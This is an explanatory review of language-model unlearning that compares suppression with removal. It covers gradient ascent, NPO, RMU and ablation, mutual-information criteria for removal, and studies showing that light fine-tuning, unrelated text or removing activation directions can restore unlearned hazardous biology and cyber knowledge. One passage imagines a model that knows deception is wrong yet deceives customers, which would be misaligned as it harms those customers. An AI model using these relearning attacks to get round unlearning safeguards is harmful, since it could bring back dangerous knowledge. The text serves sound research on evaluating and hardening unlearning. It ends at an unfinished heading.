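# Suppression versus removal: whether language models recover what ablation and unlearning take away

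## What is the difference between suppressing and removing something in a language model?

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer shows some chosen knowledge or behaviour, without retraining it from scratch. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) write in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that technical experts and policymakers have invoked it since about 2016 as a way to honour the "right to be forgotten" in European data protection law. Large language models have since led people to want copyrighted novels and instructions for making pathogens removed, as well as private addresses.

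Something is suppressed in a language model when it no longer shows in ordinary use but the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, still encode it. It is removed when the weights no longer encode it, so no method can bring it back faster than teaching it anew. Asking the model questions and reading its replies is not a reliable way to tell which has happened.

### Weights, activations and training

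A language model is a very large mathematical function, and its weights determine how that function computes. Current models have billions of weights, which stay the same from one question to the next. Activations are the intermediate numbers the model produces while processing a particular input, so they change with the question. The computation runs through a stack of layers, each of which takes in the activations of the layer below and passes its own to the layer above.

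Training begins with random weights. The developer feeds in text and measures the model's loss, or how badly it predicted each next fragment. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the fragment that came next. Gradient descent then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Pretraining repeats this over an enormous body of text and gives the model most of what it can state about the world. Fine-tuning trains an already trained model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Most unlearning methods are fine-tuning with an unusual objective.

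No one assigns a fact to a particular place in a language model. In *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, a survey of work up to mid-2026, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) describe facts as entangled with one another, so that changing the weights behind one can disturb others. A model has no equivalent of a database row that can be deleted, so unlearning needs two sets of data to guide it. The forget set is the data whose influence should be removed, and the retain set is the data on which performance should be preserved. Formal definitions put all training data outside the forget set in the retain set, but in practice the retain set is often a modest sample of ordinary text, such as passages from Wikipedia.

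### What the main methods do

Gradient ascent is training in reverse. The developer takes the usual loss on the forget set and raises it, which amounts to minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in F}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right],$$

where $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to the text $y$ after the prompt $x$, and $F$ is the forget set. A logarithm can fall without limit, so nothing tells the procedure to stop. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, found that plain gradient ascent soon ruins the whole model, which ends up producing gibberish; they call this catastrophic collapse. Gradient difference is the common repair. It adds the ordinary loss on the retain set, multiplied by a coefficient, so that the updates push the model away from the forget data while holding it to the rest.

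Negative preference optimisation (NPO), which Zhang and her colleagues proposed, puts a brake on the forgetting term itself. Let $r$ be the probability that the current model gives to a piece of forget text, divided by the probability that the original model gave it. The NPO loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{F}\left[\log\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right)\right],$$

with $\beta$ a positive constant. Differentiating it gives the gradient-ascent update multiplied by $2r^{\beta}/(1+r^{\beta})$. At the outset $r$ is 1 and so is the multiplier. Once the text has become a hundred times less likely, the multiplier (with $\beta = 1$) is about 0.02 and the push has nearly ceased. On TOFU, a benchmark built from invented biographies of 200 fictitious authors, Zhang and colleagues got reasonable results when forgetting half the data or more, where earlier methods struggled with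 a tenth.

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on activations instead of output probabilities. Nathaniel Li and colleagues introduced its forerunner in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), alongside a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and computer security. The version now in use, which *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) sets out compactly, minimises

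$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RMU}} = \left\|M_\theta(x_F) - c\,\mathbf{u}\right\|^2 + \alpha\left\|M_\theta(x_R) - M_{\theta_0}(x_R)\right\|^2.$$

Here $M_\theta(x)$ is the activations at one chosen layer on input $x$, $\mathbf{u}$ is a random direction, $c$ sets how far the activations are pushed, and $\theta_0$ are the original weights. The first term drives the activations for forget text $x_F$ towards a meaningless vector, which later layers then receive as input. The second term keeps the activations for retain text $x_R$ close to their original values.

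Specialists disagree about which unlearning methods count as removal. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, sort methods by their designers' intent, placing gradient ascent and NPO under removal and RMU under suppression. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, also sort by intent, but they place gradient ascent and NPO under suppression of outputs and RMU under obfuscation of internal representations. Intent is a poor guide to the result, because reversing the sign of the loss does not retrace the path the weights took in training. Shankar and colleagues describe the result as a new path that leaves the underlying representations largely intact. A criterion for removal should therefore be stated in terms of the weights a method leaves behind.

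### Removal as zero mutual information

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, supply one. Take a question $q$ and let $Y$ be its answer, treated as a random quantity. Let $\theta$ be the weights after the original training and $U(\theta)$ the weights after unlearning. The procedure $U$ fully removes the information about $q$ if and only if

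$$I(U(\theta); Y) = 0.$$

The symbol $I$ stands for mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Here it equals $H(Y) - H(Y\mid U(\theta))$, the uncertainty about the answer before seeing the weights minus the uncertainty that remains after seeing them. It is zero exactly when the answer and the weights are independent.

Their example is the founding year of the World Health Organization (WHO), which is 1948. Suppose a coin toss had instead decided between 1948 and 1949, so that every encyclopaedia and web page gives 1948 in one world and 1949 in the other. A developer in each world trains a model on that world's text and applies the same unlearning procedure. An investigator receives one model's weights without being told which world they came from, so she starts with one bit of uncertainty about the year, as with a fair coin toss. If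 no analysis lets her do better than guessing, the mutual information between the year and the weights is zero and the fact has been removed. The two sets of weights may still differ in that case, because training involves chance, but the difference must not depend on the year. If she can name the year every time, the mutual information is one bit and unlearning has removed nothing. If she is right nine times in ten, the weights hold at least $1 - H(0.9) \approx 0.53$ bits about the year.

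The formula does not refer to the model's answers. A model that replies "I don't know" in both worlds can still fail, because the investigator may inspect its activations or train it further. A model can also fail by making the correct answer too unlikely. Gradient ascent on the sentence giving 1948 may leave that year far less likely than 1949, and an investigator who notices the gap can infer that the answer is 1948. If the fact had been removed, the model would not favor either year.

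Researchers cannot compute exactly how much information about a fact remains in billions of weights, so they estimate a lower bound by trying to extract it. Deeb and Roger fine-tune the unlearned model on some of the forgotten facts and then test it on others. A successful attempt shows that the information is in the weights, provided that the attempt did not supply the answer. A failed attempt is weaker evidence that the information is gone, since a better attempt might have worked.

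The criterion also does not suit every kind of knowledge. Deeb and Roger apply it only to questions that are practically impossible to guess, because a model can rule out some answers, such as the WHO being founded a million years ago, without any stored information about the WHO. Facts that can be inferred from other facts are also a problem. A model that has lost a person's country of birth but still has the city can work out the country, and *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) reports that such recovery through chains of related knowledge often succeeds after unlearning. The paper proposes finding the supporting facts and unlearning enough of them to break every chain, which removes more than the original target. The criterion is even less suited to a broad skill such as programming, which has no single answer to serve as $Y$.

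### Matching a model that never had the target

The older standard compares the unlearned model with one that never saw the forget set. Researchers often call retraining from scratch without that data the "gold standard", and a comparison model of this kind is an oracle model. In the formal version that Yoon and colleagues defend, the unlearned weights must have the same probability distribution as the weights that retraining would yield. The comparison is between distributions because two runs of the same training give different weights. A looser version allows a margin. For any set $S$ of possible weights,

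$$\Pr[\Theta' \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\Theta_R \in S] + \delta,$$

and the same with the two sides exchanged, where $\Theta'$ is the unlearned model, $\Theta_R$ the retrained one, and $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are small tolerances. Other measures of distance will do, including distance between outputs, so long as the retrained model remains the point of comparison.

Comparing an unlearned model with one retrained without the forget set guards against mistaking a low score on questions about that set for success. The retrained model may still answer some of those questions partly right from general knowledge, and a model that refuses everything no longer matches it. Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, a review of more than 180 papers, note that complete retraining is generally infeasible for large models and that outside auditors cannot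 access the proprietary data. Invented facts, such as TOFU's fictional authors, help because a developer can teach them to one copy of a model and withhold them from another.

Retraining and zero mutual information can give different results as tests of removal. If the forget set is a single encyclopaedia article on the WHO, an oracle model trained without it would still learn the organisation's founding date, 1948, from thousands of other pages. An unlearned model could therefore match the oracle perfectly and still contain the date. Similarly, Bogen and colleagues point out that a developer who deletes every copyrighted image of Spiderman may still end up with a model that draws him, since it can generalise from the remaining data. Yoon and colleagues describe an opposite case, in which a developer trains a model on someone else's worked solutions to mathematics problems and later has to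 unlearn them. Afterwards the model fails on the original problems but remains good at mathematics in general. The individual answers may be gone, but the solutions still influence the model if they produced that wider ability.

The mutual-information criterion is better suited to deciding whether a model still has a particular fact. The oracle model is useful in experiments because it shows how quickly a model without the target learns it, which is the baseline for judging whether another model relearns it faster than it could be taught anew.

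### Between hidden and gone

An output filter that blocks replies about a topic is clearly suppression, because it leaves every weight unchanged. The other extreme is a model whose weights hold nothing about the target. Shankar and colleagues arrange the cases in between into three levels, from weakest to strongest. In the first, behavioural suppression, the model no longer produces the target under standard prompts. In the second, representation-level attenuation, the model's internal representations of the target are weaker, but partial recovery may still be possible. In the third, true forgetting, the model is equivalent, both internally and in its outputs, to one trained without the forget set.

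The survey matches each level to what an adversary can do. Behavioural suppression holds against someone who can only send prompts and does not search hard for one that works. Attenuation makes extraction harder for an attacker who also knows the model and the unlearning procedure. Only true forgetting helps against an attacker who has the weights. None of the families of methods that Shankar and colleagues review achieves true forgetting, though they define it as equivalence with retraining, which is a stricter standard than the absence of one fact.

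The middle level is the least well defined. The survey does not specify how much weakening moves a model from one level to the next, and activations depend on the input as well as on the weights. A fact that is barely detectable in the activations for one prompt may be easy to detect for another, or after a little more training. Weak activations therefore suggest that an intervention has affected more than the outputs, but they do not establish that the fact is gone from the weights.

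### Ablation and dissociation

Unlearning changes whatever weights will make a chosen target disappear, while ablation disables a chosen part of the network, such as a neuron, a layer or a direction in its activations, to see what changes. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) gives an unusually clear example of the difference between suppression and removal. Its model keeps its knowledge of the Harry Potter books in a separate component called a sink, which ordinary models don't have. With the sink on, the model continues the opening sentence of the first book with names such as Hogwarts and Madame Maxime. With the sink off, the text stays coherent but the references vanish, and the model's loss on the books matches that of a model retrained without them. This is suppression as long as the sink remains in the file, since anyone can switch it back on. Deleting the sink permanently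 would be a candidate for removal.

When an ablation harms one ability and spares another, researchers call this a dissociation, a term from the study of brain injury. A television that loses its colour but keeps its picture shows a single dissociation. The picture does not depend on the colour signal, but this doesn't tell us whether colour depends on the picture. In this case it does, because a television can't show colour without a picture. A double dissociation adds a case with the reverse pattern. In the nineteenth century, Paul Broca described patients who could understand speech but no longer produce it, and Carl Wernicke described others who spoke fluently but incoherently and could not understand speech. Neither ability seemed to be just a weaker form of the other, and physicians took the two patterns together as evidence that speaking and understanding rely on different parts of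 the brain.

The same reasoning applies to how language models handle human values. Value knowledge is a model's ability to state, recognise or judge what people value. Value-driven behaviour is its tendency to act in line with those values when nobody is asking about them. After an intervention, a model might still judge correctly that it is wrong to deceive a customer, yet deceive customers when it has something to sell. If the intervention removed whatever produced the honest conduct, the knowledge can exist without it, and the two are at least partly distinct. If it only suppressed that conduct, the weights may still hold everything they held before. Knowledge and conduct could then depend on the same information, which the intervention merely kept from affecting the model's actions, and a little further training might restore the honest conduct. A tendency to deal honestly also has no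 single hidden answer like 1948, so the mutual-information criterion is harder to apply, and a researcher has to rely more on comparison with a model that never had the tendency.

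## How much unlearned knowledge returns after a little fine-tuning?

The most direct way to test whether a model retains knowledge that its answers no longer show is to fine-tune it a little and ask again. But if researchers fine-tune on the forgotten facts and then ask about those same facts, they cannot tell whether the training recovered the knowledge or taught it again. Counting the training steps helps only if they can compare the model with an oracle model that never learned the facts. Deeb and Roger found that earlier relearning studies had no reliable baseline of this kind.

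### Training on some facts and testing on others

Deeb and Roger avoid this by testing only on facts that the fine-tuning leaves out. The developer starts with facts that the model answers well and that can't be inferred from one another. For example, knowing that Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975 doesn't help anyone work out that Pac-Man came out in 1980. The developer randomly divides the facts into a larger group, T, and a smaller group, V, and makes the model unlearn both. An investigator then fine-tunes the unlearned model on T and measures its accuracy on V.

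Since the facts are independent, fine-tuning on T cannot supply the answers in V. It can only reverse a general change that unlearning made to both groups, such as a tendency to avoid giving the right year for any historical event. If accuracy on V rises well above guessing, the answers were already in the weights. The objection that relearning teaches the answers applies to this design only if T and V turn out not to be independent.

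Deeb and Roger express the result as a recovery rate:

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model after retraining on } T}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after retraining on } T}$$

The original model gets the same retraining because practice with the question format can raise a score even when the model has lost nothing. Suppose the original then answers 68% of V correctly and the unlearned model 60%. The recovery rate is 60/68, or about 88%. But the questions offer four choices, so a model that has lost every fact still gets about 25% right by guessing, which gives a recovery rate of 25/68, or about 37%. Subtracting those 25 points from both scores gives 35/43, so about 81% of the above-chance accuracy came back.

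### Facts learned in pretraining

Deeb and Roger ran the test in 2024, mainly on Llama 3 8B, a model with eight billion weights that Meta lets anyone download. They used four datasets, each in five splits of 157 facts, with four splits (628 facts) as T and the fifth as V. Three of the datasets hold knowledge from pretraining: the years of twentieth-century events, exam questions from the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU, and questions from the hazardous-knowledge benchmark WMDP. Making the facts independent was hard because many WMDP questions overlap, and aggressive filtering cut 3,260 biology and computer-security questions to 785. For MMLU, they sorted the subjects into ten broad categories with little in common and put whole categories into T or V. The fourth dataset gives invented people random years of birth, which they first had to teach the model by fine-tuning.

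They compared gradient difference, RMU and a method they call random incorrect answer, which trains the model on statements of wrong choices. They unlearned from ordinary prose and tested with multiple-choice questions, so that a method could not succeed just by blocking one wording. The main comparison covers only settings in which unlearning reduced the model's accuracy on material it should keep by at most 5%.

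For facts from pretraining, all three methods had recovery rates of at least 88%, with a sampling error of at most about 5.5 percentage points. To test whether the 5% limit had made the unlearning too weak, Deeb and Roger strengthened RMU on the historical years until accuracy on the material to be kept had dropped to 25%. The model still recovered the years after retraining on T.

Deeb and Roger also checked the test on a model whose weights certainly still held the facts. They taught a model invented birthdays while holding the second half of its layers fixed, until it answered 98% correctly. Then they held the first half fixed and unlearned some of the birthdays using only the second half, so the layers that had learned them could not change. Accuracy fell to 35% on those birthdays and was 82% on others the model was meant to keep. Retraining on T quickly brought accuracy on the unlearned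 birthdays back to 83%. They expect the test to miss remaining knowledge if a method hides each fact in a different part of the network, because undoing the change for one fact would then not restore the others.

The finding has held up. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, repeated the procedure on the slightly newer Llama 3.1 8B. These are their accuracies on the held-out facts for RMU, in per cent:

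| Forget set | Original model | After unlearning | After retraining on T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer security (WMDP) | 57.6 | 28.7 | 54.6 |
| Biology (WMDP) | 64.0 | 26.7 | 49.8 |
| Years of historical events | 68.4 | 33.0 | 64.3 |

The retrained models reach 95%, 78% and 94% of the original scores. Xiao and colleagues did not retrain the original model on T for comparison, so these ratios are not quite recovery rates. The biology figure is the lowest, but RMU also did the most general damage there, lowering the model's MMLU score from 65.1 to 45.5, so some of the unrecovered accuracy may have little to do with biology. According to Xiao and colleagues, the models recover because unlearning mostly shifts activations along a few directions that many inputs share, and training on any of those inputs pushes the activations back. Methods built to resist relearning do much better. With the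 best combination they tried, the computer security score rose only from 25.9 to 31.6.

### Related text that does not contain the answer

Deeb and Roger fine-tune the model on real facts it was made to forget. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, instead use text that is related to the forget set but does not answer the test questions. They call the resulting return of knowledge benign relearning.

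In one experiment, Hu and colleagues used TOFU, the benchmark of fictitious authors. After unlearning, a model that had once completed a list of an author's books with "Le Petit Sultan" gave "Tensor Law" instead. They then fine-tuned it on questions and answers that mention only another of the author's books, and it gave "Le Petit Sultan" again. In a second experiment, they had a model unlearn the Harry Potter novels, then retrained it on passages without any sentence containing "Hermione" or "Granger". The model again named Hermione Granger when asked which character campaigns for house-elves. In both experiments, the missing name came back more than 70% of the time after light unlearning. Heavier unlearning made recovery harder, and on TOFU the success rate fell after about 40 steps of retraining.

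On WMDP, they retrained the unlearned models on general background text and had a language model grade the answers from 1 to 10. The original model, Zephyr-7B, scored 5.92. Three unlearning methods, applied through a small set of added weights, lowered the score to between 1 and 1.67, and retraining raised it to between 5.08 and 5.2. Some of the unlearned models had been producing near-gibberish, so part of the gain is probably a return to fluent, relevant prose, which is easier to recover than a correct answer.

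RMU was a partial exception. Hu and colleagues easily restored multiple-choice answers after RMU but could not get the model to complete sentences with the lost content. The same model can therefore appear to have recovered the knowledge on one kind of test but not on another.

Hu and colleagues ran a small experiment to test why retraining on text without the answer can bring the answer back. They trained a model on long lists of first names in which "Anthony Mark" appeared as a pair, made it unlearn the lists, and then retrained it on the portions ending with "Anthony". The probability of "Mark" after "Anthony" rose, although "Mark" was nowhere in the retraining text. Recovery depended on how strongly the original lists linked the names. After 17 steps of retraining, the pair returned in every test when it had appeared seven times in each list, in 23% of tests when it had appeared three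 times, and never when it had appeared once. Unlearning had lowered the probability of both names but left the association between them in place.

*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) models how strongly a training update on one piece of text changes a language model's predictions for another. In this theory, forgotten content returns when retraining affects the model's predictions for that content more strongly than its predictions for the alternatives. The theory covers only knowledge acquired by fine-tuning, because its assumptions do not hold for pretraining.

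### Topic or sentence structure?

Hu and colleagues thought recovery depended mainly on how closely the retraining text was related to the unlearned material, and results from 2025 seemed to support them. *BLUR* (2025), a benchmark built by Hu and several of the same collaborators, includes retraining texts at three levels of relevance. For Harry Potter, these were a description of Harry, general material about wizards, and "Lorem ipsum" filler. All three undid some of the unlearning, and the more relevant texts undid more. *Reliable Unlearning Harmful Information in LLMs with Metamorphosis Representation Projection* (2025) reports a similar effect from text that resembles the forget set without repeating it. Most methods had brought accuracy below 0.40 (guessing gives 0.35). One pass through the new text raised it above 0.45, and five passes raised it to about 0.5.

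Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, found a flaw in the evidence that fine-tuning on related text restores more unlearned knowledge. The BLUR texts differ in length, and BLUR measures recovery after one complete pass, so longer texts get more training steps. Recovery also rises and falls during training, so a single measurement is unreliable. When Yoon and colleagues gave every text the same number of steps and used the highest recovery reached during training, most of the advantage of related text disappeared. On Harry Potter, the filler text did about as well as the description of Harry.

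They then set topic against sentence structure directly, again with TOFU's invented authors. The forgotten questions asked for an author's full name: who was born in Kuwait City on a given date? One retraining set asked other things about the same authors, such as where Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born. The other asked for full names in the same form of words, but about different authors whom the model had never unlearned. To measure how alike two sentences are on the surface, they used

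$$\text{Sim}(s_1, s_2) = 1 - \frac{d(s_1, s_2)}{\max(|s_1|, |s_2|)},$$

where $d$ is the smallest number of single-character edits that turns one sentence into the other and $|s|$ is a sentence's length. The set with the same form of words had an average similarity of 0.4513 to the forgotten questions, and the set about the same authors 0.2349.

For all three unlearning methods tested, fine-tuning on questions worded like the forgotten ones restored clearly more than fine-tuning on questions about the same authors. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, a few steps on questions about different authors, worded the same way, brought the forgotten names back, while many steps on questions about the same authors restored nothing. This happened even though the forgotten names appear only in the questions about the same authors, often beside the birthplace.

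Yoon and colleagues explain this by looking at which words unlearning suppresses. An answer such as "The full name of the fictitious author born in Kuwait City is Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti" has a template, which recurs across answers, and a keyword, the name. The ratio of the average loss on the template to the average loss on the keyword rose throughout unlearning, which had mostly made the template unlikely. Fine-tuning on any text with the same template restores it, and the model then produces the name.

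To test this explanation, they had GPT-4o paraphrase the questions to be forgotten in many ways before unlearning, which cut their average similarity to the retraining questions from 0.4513 to 0.2241. The loss ratio then settled near 1, and after 50 steps of unlearning the names no longer came back. Their evidence from BLUR is weaker, because the similarity scores for the three Harry Potter texts are 0.1894, 0.1767 and 0.1818, and differences that small explain little. The result is also relevant to the T and V test, where questions in the two groups often share phrasing. Retraining on T probably works partly by restoring that phrasing, though the answers in V still have to come from the weights.

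### Text with no connection to the subject

Fine-tuning on filler text or ordinary web pages can be enough to restore unlearned knowledge. In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) applied unlearning to biology knowledge in two models, then fine-tuned them on general web text. Llama 3 8B originally answered 69.6% of biology questions correctly. LLMU, a method based on gradient ascent, reduced this to 11.7%, and fine-tuning raised it to 71.3%. With RMU, accuracy fell to 13.6% and returned to 69.5%. Results on WMDP were similar. The fine-tuning ran for 1,000 steps, but 100 were enough in most cases.

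The unlearned model scored 11.7%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four choices, because it often gave no usable answer. When it did answer, it was right 57.2% of the time, so much of its knowledge of biology was already showing before any retraining. LLMU also badly disrupted the models' handling of ordinary text. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, rose from 7.9 to about two billion for the other model, Zephyr. Retraining on web text about any subject would repair that kind of damage. Doshi and Stickland conclude that the unlearning methods had trained the models to apply a filter that stops them answering. Their web text was not screened for biology, so it may have taught a little, but 100 steps on random web pages are unlikely to have taught most of a biology course. Yoon and colleagues' experiments with filler text, which has no content to teach, also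 suggest that retraining restores access to knowledge rather than teaching it again.

### Pretrained and fine-tuned facts

Deeb and Roger got a very different result on the invented birthdays than on the other three datasets, with a recovery rate below 35% after gradient difference and random incorrect answer. They also retrained a model that had never seen the birthdays, and its best score on V was 31.2%, slightly above chance, as the best of several rounds of guessing tends to be. If the original model scored above 90% on the birthdays, a model that knew none of them would have a recovery rate of at most about 35%. The measured rates are therefore roughly what removal would produce. The test could also detect hidden birthdays, since it found them in the model with half its layers frozen.

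An earlier version of the paper reported the opposite. The random name generator had produced a few duplicates among the 785 entries, so some names appeared with two different birthdays, and with that dataset the test recovered the information. After a reviewer asked about duplicates, Deeb and Roger replaced them, and the recovery largely vanished for these two methods.

RMU's recovery rate on the birthdays, by contrast, stayed high. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) reports a similar contrast and includes an oracle model for comparison. The study unlearned a tenth of a dataset, then retrained on a tenth of the unlearned data. Little of the forgotten text could be recovered from the oracle at any point. More could be recovered from RMU than from NPO by the end, and one version of NPO stayed close to the oracle. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026), which studies relearning in models of knowledge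 graphs (databases of linked facts), likewise gives the retrained comparison model the same fine-tuning as the unlearned one. This supplies the baseline that Deeb and Roger had complained was missing.

Fine-tuned knowledge does sometimes return, however. The fictional authors in TOFU returned readily in the experiments of Hu and of Yoon. One likely reason is that TOFU has 20 questions about each author, which tie the name to a birthplace, books and family, whereas each birthday links a name only to a year. In the experiment with paired names, a pair that had appeared once never came back. The unlearning texts also differed. Deeb and Roger used several rewordings of each fact, much like the paraphrasing that prevented recovery on TOFU. But they reworded the pretrained facts in the same way, and those returned, so wording cannot explain the gap between pretrained and fine-tuned knowledge.

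Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes comparatively superficial changes, which are easy to reverse, but they tested only one fine-tuned dataset. Later work found a similar gap between fine-tuned and pretrained knowledge in models that handle images as well as text, though it measured how hard the knowledge is to unlearn, not whether it returns. *PULSE* (2025) found that unlearning fine-tuned knowledge reduced such a model's general ability by at most about 10%, while unlearning pretrained knowledge reduced it by over 90%. Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, compared real faces and landmarks, which two models knew from pretraining, with fictitious ones taught by fine-tuning. With the same NPO settings, the models' knowledge of the fictitious ones collapsed within the first pass through the data, while their knowledge of the real ones declined much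 more slowly.

Chew and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for the gap. A developer can always undo fine-tuning by going back to the earlier weights, and this costs nothing else. Pretrained knowledge has no such earlier point. Suppose that the model's score on the target has to fall by $\gamma$, and that the score can change by at most $K$ for each unit of distance the weights move. The weights must then move at least $\gamma/K$. If moving away from the original weights damages other knowledge at a rate that grows with the square of the distance, with strength $\mu$, the loss of other knowledge is at least

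$$\frac{\mu\gamma^2}{2K^2} - \frac{\varepsilon_0\gamma}{K},$$

where $\varepsilon_0$ is a small allowance for any direction that improves the other knowledge at first. The bound is positive so long as that allowance is small enough. The assumption that every movement does damage carries most of the argument, and Chew and colleagues acknowledge that it is a strong one. The other half shows only that a free way back exists. A developer who still had the earlier weights would not need unlearning, and nothing guarantees that an unlearning method will find the way back without them.

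The gap affects how far unlearning results can be trusted, because invented facts are convenient for testing. Six of the eight earlier image-and-text benchmarks that Chew and colleagues list test only knowledge added by fine-tuning. In 2024, Deeb and Roger recommended testing on pretrained facts, because the invented birthdays in their own tests made some methods look more robust than they were.

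The text from which a model first learned a fact also affects how hard the fact is to unlearn, even among fine-tuned facts. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, taught several models the same invented biographies in different forms and then unlearned some of the facts. They scored how well each method forgot the target facts while keeping the rest. Unlearning was harder when only the facts to be forgotten had been taught with three paraphrases each. It was easier when only the facts to be kept, or all the facts, had been taught this way.

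Mixing facts in one paragraph had the largest effect. When a target fact had shared a passage with facts the model should keep, unlearning scored close to 0.5 in nearly every case, compared with about 0.6 or more for facts learned one at a time. Unlearning worked better when it covered the whole paragraph, or when each fact had its own sentence within the paragraph.

Ordinary web pages and books mix facts in this way, which may partly explain why pretrained knowledge is so hard to remove. Wu and colleagues could not test this, because the developers of public models disclose little about their pretraining data and training a large model from scratch was too expensive. They also measured only the trade-off between forgetting some facts and keeping others. It is still unknown whether facts learned in mixed paragraphs return more readily after retraining.

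## Does recovery prove that the knowledge was still in the weights?

When an unlearned model answers questions correctly again after a little fine-tuning, the answers may have come from knowledge still in its weights or from the fine-tuning. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, argue that the usual tests often can't distinguish these cases. They think a test that supplies answers makes unlearning look less effective than it was, while a test that uses only one question format may miss knowledge that another format would show.

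Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) had earlier raised doubts about the benchmarks. They made simple, harmless changes to several popular ones and found cases where supposedly unlearned information was still accessible, or where unlearning had damaged knowledge the model should have kept. Feng and colleagues extend the doubt to fine-tuning and optimised prompts, the stronger tests that provide most of the evidence for suppression.

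### Fine-tuning can teach answers to questions it leaves out

Feng and colleagues wrote TOFU-MCQ, a set of 2,000 multiple-choice questions, ten for each of TOFU's 200 invented authors. They fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a small model released before TOFU existed, on 100, 200 or 500 of the questions, and its accuracy on held-out questions rose significantly. Phi-1.5 had no knowledge of these authors to recover, so the fine-tuning must have produced the gain.

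Feng and colleagues attribute this to spurious correlations in the data, but don't say which ones. Names are one likely source. Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, for example, was born in Kuwait City, and a model that learns to use such clues can guess the birthplaces of authors it was not trained on. Another source may be that the two groups of questions cover some of the same authors. Feng and colleagues describe each question as concerning a different person, but there are ten questions per author. If they split the questions at random, a training set of 500 would include at least one question about roughly 94% of the authors, and some of the gain would come from ordinary learning about the same people.

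The problem can be stated with the mutual information that Deeb and Roger use to define removal. Let $A$ be the fine-tuning data, $U(\theta)$ the unlearned weights and $Y$ the held-out answers. Then

$$I(A, U(\theta); Y) = I(A; Y) + I(U(\theta); Y \mid A).$$

The left side is the total information about the answers in the data and the weights together. On the right, $I(A;Y)$ is the information the data provide without the model, and $I(U(\theta);Y\mid A)$ is what the weights add. Accuracy after fine-tuning reflects the total. Deeb and Roger choose independent facts so that $I(A;Y)$ is close to zero, but the Phi-1.5 result suggests that it is not close to zero for TOFU-MCQ. An investigator can correct for this by giving the same fine-tuning to a model that never had the target and counting only the excess over that model's score as recovery.

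Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) report this comparison for TOFU's original text in *Distance Is Not Enough*. They fine-tuned two kinds of model, RMU models and models that had never seen the forget set, on retain data, forget data, or both. The scores below are averages over forget sets of three sizes, and a higher score means that more of the forgotten text can be extracted from the model.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After retain data | After forget data | After both |
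|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, never taught | 0.064 | 0.063 | 0.081 | 0.071 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, RMU | 0.105 | 0.412 | 0.420 | 0.742 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, never taught | 0.064 | 0.071 | 0.085 | 0.082 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, RMU | 0.054 | 0.123 | 0.139 | 0.755 |

The models that had never seen the forget set barely improved, even when the fine-tuning data included it, so the same training can't have taught the RMU models the knowledge they showed afterwards. This is compatible with the result on Phi-1.5, because a model can often use a clue in the wording to pick one of four options, but it can't reproduce a passage that way. Such clues also can't explain some of the earlier recoveries on TOFU. For example, a model in Hu and colleagues' experiment again named the invented book "Le Petit Sultan" without choosing from a list.

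### A 32-point gain from five examples

Feng and colleagues illustrate the usual interpretation of recovery with an RMU model from *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024). The original model, Zephyr-7B, answered 64.4% of WMDP's biology questions correctly. RMU lowered this to 29.9%, and fine-tuning on five examples raised it to 62.4%. Feng and colleagues write that these examples came from the retain set, which would make the recovery more striking, but Łucki and colleagues drew them from the forget set. The correction changes little, because fine-tuning on ten examples from the retain set raised accuracy to 61.6%.

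The benchmark has 1,273 biology questions, so the gain is about 414 correct answers. Five examples can't contain that many facts. They also didn't have to teach the model to answer multiple-choice questions, because it still scored 57.1% on the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU after RMU, down from 58.1%. Most of the biology it showed after fine-tuning must have been in the weights already, unless the examples taught it a pattern in how WMDP's correct options are written.

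Łucki and colleagues did not run the same fine-tuning on a model that lacked the biology knowledge, so their experiment can't measure the effect of such a regularity, though that effect is unlikely to be large. In a separate test, they compared the original model with the unlearned one to find particular directions in the activations, then removed those directions without changing the weights. Accuracy rose to 64.7%. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), which studies methods in the same family as RMU, reports that fine-tuning on forgotten biology also restores forgotten knowledge of computer security, which biology texts don't teach.

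The 62.4% figure is weaker evidence of how well the model can use what it recovered. Łucki and colleagues took the model's answer to be whichever of the letters A to D it gave the highest probability, even if it would have written something else. They also report the best result for five examples, which somewhat favours the attack. The experiment is good evidence that RMU left most of the biology knowledge in place, but it doesn't show that the model could explain any of it.

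### Could a prompt carry the answers?

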